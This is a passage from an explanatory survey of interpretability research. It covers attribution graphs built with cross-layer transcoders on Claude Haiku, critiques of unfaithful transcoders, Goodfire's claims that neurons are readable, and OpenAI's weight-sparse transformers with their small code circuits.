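| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by 0.17, and roughly halving those 55 lowers it by another 0.12. The score comes from adding up edges in the local replacement model, not from ablating the rest of the original model, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the 55 nodes preserve 70% of the original model's performance.

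### From 36+59 to a diagram

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Many nodes are near-duplicates, because transcoder features tend to be very specific. For example, the researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They therefore group features with a similar role on the prompt into "supernodes". They do this by hand because none of the automatic methods that they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

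Addition is a good test of the labels because researchers can plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they grouped Haiku's features into several parallel pathways. One pathway computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activate a group that responds to this combination and promotes sums ending in 5. Other pathways estimate the size of the answer. For example, features for numbers near 30 and near 59 lead to features for sums around 92. The pathways converge on features for sums ending in 95, and the model outputs "95".

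The groups in the middle, which the researchers call lookup-table features, are there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature that reads both numbers directly computes a function of the first plus a function of the second. Its inputs for different sums must therefore satisfy

h(1+4) + h(2+3) = h(1+3) + h(2+4)

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature is active for 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would then also respond to 1+3 or 2+4. The network needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular combinations.

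Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram by setting each supernode's features to the negative of their normal values in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the whole last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact. The model then answered "98" with confidence, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered "91". Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit pathway. These results support the separation between the pathways well, but the diagram did not reliably predict the exact answer.

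The complete plots also exposed labelling mistakes. The researchers had looked only at text examples when they labelled a feature for "6 + 9" as one for any sum ending in 5. Most behaviours have no complete set of inputs to check against, and the researchers expect the labels for those behaviours to be worse.

The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams can account for, because they had left out features they considered necessary but uninteresting, such as those that mark the prompt as a maths problem. The completeness score covers only the pruned graph, so the diagram of 36+59 that people read has no score.

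### What the perturbations test

Changing a cross-layer feature is complicated because it writes to several layers. The researchers calculate the altered MLP outputs for a chosen range of layers, hold the outputs fixed at those values, and let the later MLPs respond. They keep the attention patterns fixed throughout. Inside the range, one feature's direct effect on another matches the graph automatically, so the informative results are the effects further along, such as those on a third feature or on the model's answer.

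Other choices made a positive result more likely. The researchers usually changed whole supernodes at once and picked the range of layers that had the largest effect. They also often had to push features well below zero. In one acronym prompt, reversing the sign of a supernode for "say a word with A in second place" barely affected the answer. The effect was clear only when they set the supernode to −5 times its normal value.

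They also ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. They then made the same changes in the original 18-layer model and in its local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably with each further layer, and the predicted sizes of the effects became inaccurate faster than their directions, especially with larger transcoders. The graphs are therefore fairly good evidence about a few neighbouring steps but much weaker evidence about a long chain.

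A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports more demanding tests. In one, Haiku wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ended it with "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", which changed the probability of the last word only when they did it at the line break. The interventions at other tokens serve as a control, which most of the perturbation tests lack. In another test, they replaced the "Texas" features in the question about Dallas with "California" features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

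Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are their successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the graphs don't show which.

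### Errors, suppressed features and attention

Some graphs fail because error nodes dominate. Haiku refused a user's request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The researchers could see features related to refusal but could not trace what had activated them. The transcoder had seen little text like this in training, so it reconstructed the activations badly.

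Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes a model's answer depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. A graph of a question about Michael Jordan alone would not show the suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", for which the features were active. This method works if someone already suspects what is missing, but otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

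The largest gap is that the method doesn't explain attention patterns. It holds them fixed, so the graph shows what information a head copied but not why the head attended to that position. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces Haiku's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out how the model finds the name that followed the previous "Aunt", a step researchers had already explained with induction heads. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how the model identified option B as correct.

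Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. Before the scores become an attention pattern, a head's score for a pair of positions is

score = x(q)ᵀ · W_QK · x(k)

where x(q) and x(k) are the residual stream at the position attending and the position attended to, and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. If both vectors are sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for errors and constants. Features with activations 2 and 3 and directions that give 0.5 through W_QK add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

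Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carried each edge. If two features are five layers apart in a model with 16 heads per layer, information can pass through one head or none at each layer, which gives 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, routes. They therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer here instead of transcoders, so that each edge spans only one layer. The drawback is that effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, and an edge may describe the model only very close to the original prompt.

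In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of these heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to change between 3% and 10% of the heads. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change less than half as many, so they suspect that other heads had been compensating, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and moving those features to another option could change the model's choice.

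The extended method was also used to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attended from the colour word to "banana" when the colour was right, and another set did so when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first recalled the banana's colour and then compared it with the one in the question, as one might expect. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18+5=23.

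Attention is still only partly explained. Positions compete for a head's attention, so a full explanation would also cover why the head ignored the other positions. The researchers still have to look for those effects by hand. They also could not work out how Haiku recognized 1945 as the correct answer, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

### Transcoders that compute the right output in the wrong way

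All of these graphs rest on the transcoder, which learns to match the MLPs' outputs. Two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs, and then a graph with no errors at all could still describe the wrong one. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a small example, which he presents as preliminary. A network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input:

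yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on varied inputs learns the same ReLU units as the network. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that detects this input and produces the whole output for it, although the network has no such mechanism. Memorizing the input lowers the sparsity penalty because it takes one active feature, while the true solution takes three.

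The difference becomes visible when the input changes slightly. In the real network, changing the first number affects only the first output. In the transcoder, it also changes the activity of the memorized feature, and therefore the second and third outputs. To correct this, Olah penalized the transcoder for responding differently from the network to small input changes. The memorized feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly off. He does not expect the method to transfer perfectly to language models, because superposition produces small responses that a good transcoder should not copy.

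Olah's transcoder covered a single layer. In February 2026, Lange and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argued that letting features write to many layers adds a further problem. They built a two-layer network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table and produced the final answer directly. The transcoder's graph therefore shows no connection between the two layers, although the real network needs the second layer to use the first layer's output, and cutting that connection breaks the computation.

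The training penalty encourages this shortcut, because collapsing several steps into one early feature reduces it even if the model really takes those steps one at a time. In Anthropic's version, the penalty on a feature depends on the length of the vectors it writes to all layers, joined into one long vector. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2. Four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 4. If the penalty instead counts active features, the single feature counts as 1 and the four separate features count as 4.

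The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also compared graphs for Gemma-2-2B reciting the MIT software licence, at the point where the next word is "sell". The single-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested pure memorization.

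The experiment with the invented licence supports the single-layer account, but nobody knows the true mechanism, and Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph could be right. Their two-layer network also has only 16 possible inputs, few enough for a lookup table to be practical. They proposed a separate penalty for what a feature writes to each layer, but had not yet tested it. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case of the same problem in the Copenhagen example, where the single-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers and the merged features hid this.

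Better reconstruction would not necessarily help, because both graph scores measure only how much influence comes from error nodes. The lookup-table transcoder has no reconstruction error, so its graphs would get the maximum of 1 on both scores.

Reconstruction is still far from perfect in larger models. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with a fixed total of 360 active features per token that training could distribute among the 36 layers. On average, 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs remained unexplained, and in some middle layers about 40%. Over 100 prompts, the completeness score averaged 0.902 and the replacement score 0.617, which means that about 38% of the influence on the output originated in error nodes. Doubling the number of available features lowered the unexplained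 variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many features. The last layer received only 0.9 active features on average, compared with 14.4 for layer 16. Zhuo and colleagues point out that features from earlier layers help reconstruct the last layers' outputs, which fits Lange's account.

### Matching 75 features with 50

Influence pruning scores each feature by its edges, so it can miss features that matter mainly in combination. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, April 2026) addresses this by selecting cross-layer features differently. PIE also prunes before it generates descriptions, so only the surviving features need them. Its basic score applies edge attribution patching to each feature at each token position and adds up the feature's estimated effects over every place it writes to. PIE keeps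 the features with the largest scores, up to a fixed number per prompt.

They then reconsider the features near the cutoff. For a borderline feature b and a feature c that is already safely included, they calculate

synergy = M(b, c) − M(b) − M(c)

where M is how much of the task performance the features restore. If each restores 0.1 alone and both together restore 0.5, the synergy is 0.3. The borderline feature moves up the ranking if its typical synergy with a sample of eight included features is positive. In Llama-3.2-1B, this rescued a feature for words beginning with J, which strengthened the effect of a later feature for given names. Negative synergy suggests that two features are redundant, and the method does not penalize a feature for it.

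On the indirect-object task, 50 features chosen in this way matched 75 chosen by the basic score, leaving a third fewer features to describe. In Llama-3.2-1B, both sets had a KL divergence of 1.22 from the full model. In Gemma-2-2B, the values were 0.82 for the 50 features and 0.81 for the 75. It took about 4,000 randomly selected active features to match 100 chosen by the basic score, so most active features contribute little to this task.

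The smaller sets are still poor substitutes for the model. With 50 features, faithfulness was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Gemma, and with 200 it was 0.43 and 0.55. Results in Gemma varied so much between prompts that the standard deviation at 50 features, 0.40, was larger than the average. The advantage from synergy had almost disappeared at 100 features. Chen, He and Mesgarani consider sets of 400 or more too large for a person to understand, so on this task the readable sets lose much of the model's preference for the right name. The 50 features can also differ from prompt to prompt, so an explanation of the whole task would need more than 50.

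## Small circuits around individual neurons in large models

Attribution graphs depend on a second network, which may reproduce a model's outputs through different computations. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability startup Goodfire argued that this second network is often unnecessary because the model's own neurons are already readable. They also pick a single neuron and trace what activates it and how later neurons use its output, whereas attribution graphs follow one prompt from input to output.

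Nick Cammarata made the general argument in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he describes as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata coauthored, reported detailed measurements of one language model.

### The evidence from image recognition

Cammarata challenges superposition, the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. A car detector seemed to spread its signal over several neurons that detect dogs. They thought the network was storing the car signal in a combination of neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now considers this a mistake, because no later neuron recovers the car signal from that combination.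 He also knows of no other published circuit with a structure that fits superposition.

Another well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it detects a V shape found in both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata's retraining experiments are stronger evidence than new readings of old examples. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. If the original neurons had been hard to interpret because there were too few of them, a network of the same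 size should have had the same problem. He concludes that flaws in the architecture had overloaded the late layers, and that weak interpretability tools made those layers look even less coherent.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If the small networks had instead saved space by combining unrelated concepts, their neurons should have been harder to read.

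These results are evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. They are much weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than the contents of a picture. The 99–100% figure applies to one layer of one retrained image network.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends its response to related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training could easily think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

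His estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. He and his colleagues did not yet understand the other 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

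Earlier studies found neurons far harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But those studies used different models, tools and criteria, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% does not show how much more interpretable neurons have become.

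The 90% also depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the researcher includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. The audit tool used only the preceding text, so it mistakenly recorded unrelated jobs for this neuron in places where the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata warns readers not to treat the percentage as precise.

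### Keeping the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this design, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. The neurons are gated, as in Llama, so each activation is a product of two quantities:

h = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g · σ(g)

If the gate value g is 3, SiLU(g) is about 2.86, and the activation is 5.7 for u = 2 or −5.7 for u = −2, so one neuron can have two poles. If g is −3, SiLU(g) is only −0.14, and the same values of u give −0.28 and 0.28, so a closed gate leaves a weak activation rather than exactly zero.

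The researchers tested how much these weak activations matter by setting them to zero. On each forward pass, they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts, which removed 92.2% of expert-neuron activations (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

An average over ordinary text can hide larger effects on particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues treat reasoning separately and describe restoring it with "double-negative" activations. The name fits the case above, where g and u are both negative and the result is a small positive number. Selecting activations by strength alone can easily discard these.

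Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from its strongest activations, the about 6% that were above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. The neuron descriptions are also most accurate in those ranges.

The selection of 320 neurons can change with every token, and it preserves the model's predictions in general rather than one behaviour, so it is not a circuit in the sense used for subject–verb agreement. The test shows that most activations can be removed for any one token, but not that a fixed set of neurons is enough for a task.

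### Subcircuits and modes

Tigges and colleagues study what a neuron does by tracing the earlier neurons that drive its activation and the later neurons that use its output. This gives a small subcircuit around the neuron, which can differ between contexts. They then cluster the subcircuits into "modes", groups in which the neuron serves a similar function.

Suppose a neuron fires strongly in three passages. In two, earlier neurons for place names supply most of its input, and later neurons use its output to promote city names. In the third, its input comes from neurons for storms, and its output promotes words about damage. The neuron would then have two modes, and the place-name mode would account for two of the three passages.

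Most of the neurons the researchers studied had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. Neurons with more than one mode had only a few. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have more than one meaning.

A neuron with two modes sends the same vector to the residual stream in both, except for its strength and sign. Later neurons have to use the rest of the context to distinguish the modes. Suppose a later neuron promotes "Denver" only if its input exceeds 5. The Colorado neuron adds 4 in either mode, and other neurons add 3 when the text is about a place but nothing when it is about a storm. The total is 7 for the place and 4 for the storm, so the later neuron promotes "Denver" only for the place. Explaining this result requires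 the other neurons as well as the label "Colorado".

Looking at what a neuron contributes can also show that it has the same function on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". An automatically generated description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name.

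Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports the Goodfire account with different methods and models. But the result is narrower than Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts in different contexts without ever contributing them together.

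### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A good description should predict the neuron's behaviour on new text, so they tested whether a judge model, given only the description, could tell if the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

Random text makes for an easy comparison because a random passage is unlikely to resemble one about Colorado. If strong activations are rare, an accurate judge can also produce many false positives. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 10,000 passages and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 16% of its positive predictions would be correct.

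Simulation is a harder test because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token. If a description is accurate, replacing the ablated neuron's activations with ones simulated from the description should undo some of the damage that ablation causes. In the high-activation range, the simulations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone, which may be less than the total damage. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that could be undone, 73% would be a reduction of about 0.058, or 58% of the total.

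The descriptions also made it possible to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, since summarizing familiar examples would not be enough. But this test covers only the strongest response, so a description that mentioned Colorado and omitted tornadoes could pass.

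### How many neurons one token needs

The sparsity result came from a single model, so inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token uses the whole MLP, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

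Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
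| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody could read through 286,000 neurons to explain one word, even if each had a perfect label. But these counts may overstate how many neurons are necessary, because ranking neurons by activation strength ignores how much each one affects the output, and a better ranking might keep fewer. A 2.9% rise in loss is also a smaller absolute increase for a model with a lower loss, so the test is somewhat stricter for better models.

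The Goodfire model looks less sparse when all its active neurons are counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, it has a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. Including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons that their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss limit.

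The choice of a mixture-of-experts model may also make neurons look cleaner than they would in a dense model. *The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, found that expert neurons were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the gap grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. This may be partly because each expert processes only the tokens routed to it. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Cammarata's own estimate for Qwen3-32B, a dense model, suggests that routing is not the whole explanation.

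### Readable neurons and explained behaviour

Describing a neuron is different from explaining a behaviour with a few neurons. Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit of about 200 neurons is evidence that such an explanation is possible for one grammatical task. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's proposal as a reason to study neurons directly. It also points to small sets of neurons that perform parts of arithmetic, such as detecting the range a number falls in.

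Factual recall is spread across more neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so descriptions of individual neurons are readable and useful, but a short list of neurons would leave out much of how the model recalls the fact.

Neurons can be useful even without a complete circuit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

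There is also some evidence that transcoders rediscover neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features match individual neurons in what they read, what they write and when they are active. An MLP's top neuron activations accounted for most of its computation and were about as interpretable as transcoder features. The transcoder features that matched no neuron varied between training runs and did not match how the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. But they represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron did, so replacing transcoders with neurons would lose some information.

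### The critics

Some researchers called Cammarata's essay a historic advance. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took particular interest in his work while the company was discussing acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Both commented before the November paper came out. Its ablations and prediction tests partly answer Potts, because they replace parts of the hunch with measurements. They do less to answer Hilton, whose objection concerns how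 much of a whole model anyone can explain.

In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work but returns to the field's original aims, which include anticipating harmful behaviour in new situations. How readable a model appears may depend on the texts researchers choose. This matters especially for modes. If a neuron has a second function that appears only on unusual prompts, a study of ordinary text will give that function little weight or miss it, and the neuron will seem to have only one function.

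inneratom-ai has invited Goodfire's researchers to respond and plans to test the 90% estimate with a separate labelling study. Even if that estimate holds, the connections between neurons remain a problem. Llama 3.1 8B has about 206 million possible pairs of neurons between one layer and the next, and many of those pairs may be linked only by interference weights.

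## Language models trained to have few connections

Even if every neuron in an ordinary language model were labelled, the connections between them would be too numerous to read, and some would be interference weights that do nothing useful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training small transformers with few connections, in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. They then pruned the models to find the circuits for particular tasks.

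Training a model to have few connections differs from using sparse autoencoders or transcoders, which limit how many features are active at once but not how many connections each feature has. In his forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the main advantage of sparse weights is certainty that the units have few connections and that none of those are interference weights. However, such models are very expensive to train.

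### Keeping only the largest weights

The models have roughly the same design as GPT-2 and learn from Python code. After every training step, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The optimizer still calculates updates for the weights at zero, so a deleted connection can return if its update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the weights that were kept. Training starts with all the weights in use and steadily lowers the number allowed, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. A milder rule allows only about a quarter of the activations at each node location to be nonzero.

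Sparse weights make it useful to look at single coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. In an ordinary transformer, the stream has no privileged basis, so there is little reason for a concept to line up with one channel. In a weight-sparse model, rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so the limit on nonzero weights favours concepts that occupy one channel or a few.

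The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. A node is a single neuron, a single channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight. The simplest MLP circuit has one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another, which makes three nodes and two edges.

### Pruning to a target loss

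Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set or "+=" if it is a string.

For each task, the researchers trained a mask that keeps or removes each node, minimizing a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes kept. They replaced the value of each removed node with its average over the training text (mean ablation). The same mask applied to every prompt and every word, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt. Because an all-or-nothing mask gives no useful gradient, the algorithm substituted the gradient of a smooth curve. It then adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit's loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of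 about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

Circuits in a weight-sparse model had, on average, about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the sparse model intact severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

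Making a model sparser without changing its size gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. When the researchers instead widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights constant, the circuits shrank and the predictions improved. A wider model has more places to put the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

### Closing a string

The researchers studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

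1. At the opening quotation mark, two neurons in the first MLP write to two residual channels. One channel is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Near the end of the model, an attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. From the last word of the string, it attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

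Suppose the match between query and key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other positions. The head then gives the mark e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or 94%, of its attention. If the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head writes 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer.

The head's query hardly varies, so the explanation treats it as a constant. Gao and colleagues found that, on ordinary code, fixing the query at one value raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for deleting the query, so the simplification is close but not exact.

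The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text, while others also respond to unrelated things. The explanation is therefore complete for this task but not for everything these nodes do.

### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to close a list with "]" or a nested list with "]]". The researchers were "reasonably confident" that the model does it as follows. A value channel in an early attention head is active at each opening bracket. The head attends about equally to every earlier position, so its output is the average of this channel over the text so far, which serves as a measure of nesting depth. A later head attends to the text only if this measure is high enough, and then it promotes "]]". Otherwise, it attends to a fixed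 alternative called an attention sink.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the later head's threshold is 0.1. A flat list with 1 opening bracket in 20 tokens gives 0.05, and a nested list with 4 in 20 gives 0.2, so the model handles both correctly. But if longer rows stretch the nested list to 80 tokens, its average drops to 0.05 and the model should wrongly choose "]". Adding a comment with three unmatched opening brackets to the flat list should make the model treat it as nested, since 4 brackets in 23 tokens give 0.17.

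Both mistakes occurred. The model closed a flat list with "]]" when a comment was added, and it closed very long nested lists with "]". The error on long lists occurred in the complete model, with nothing ablated. Like Wang's test with repeated names, this is stronger evidence than a low loss in the pruned circuit. Dense models of similar ability also made this error, so they have the same weakness, though not necessarily the same circuit.

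The account of bracket counting is also less complete than the one for strings. The researchers got a circuit of 7 nodes and 4 edges by removing components they judged redundant and rescaling two activations to compensate. The channels in their description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the 11 attention channels and 48 neurons they left out have another 1,217. The researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

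For the third task, they could give only a partial explanation. In "current = set()", one head appears to copy the name "current" to the position of "set()". When the variable appears again, a later head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), states that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

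### Cost and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Modern chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model's weights break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the general-purpose units can do about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and so will probably never reach the ability of leading models.

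They also could not keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even GPT-2 small is larger than that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed both the size limit and the cost as problems in November 2026.

One way around this drawback may be to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models in both directions before every attention and MLP block. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards final predictions that match the dense model's when one model runs up to some block and the other finishes from the translated activations.

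The researchers tested the bridges on two dense-model behaviours. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for quotation marks from "double" to "single", then used the bridges to translate the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. This worked less well for a channel that helps predict a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". These preliminary results suggest that some channels correspond to directions the dense model uses, but they do not show that the two models have the same circuits.

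Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model instead of training a new one. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each coordinate between A and B becomes a unit with few inputs and few outputs, which researchers can score and ablate like a neuron. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and adjusted the nonzero values, the loss was 3.44. They also trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, which reached a loss of 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text.

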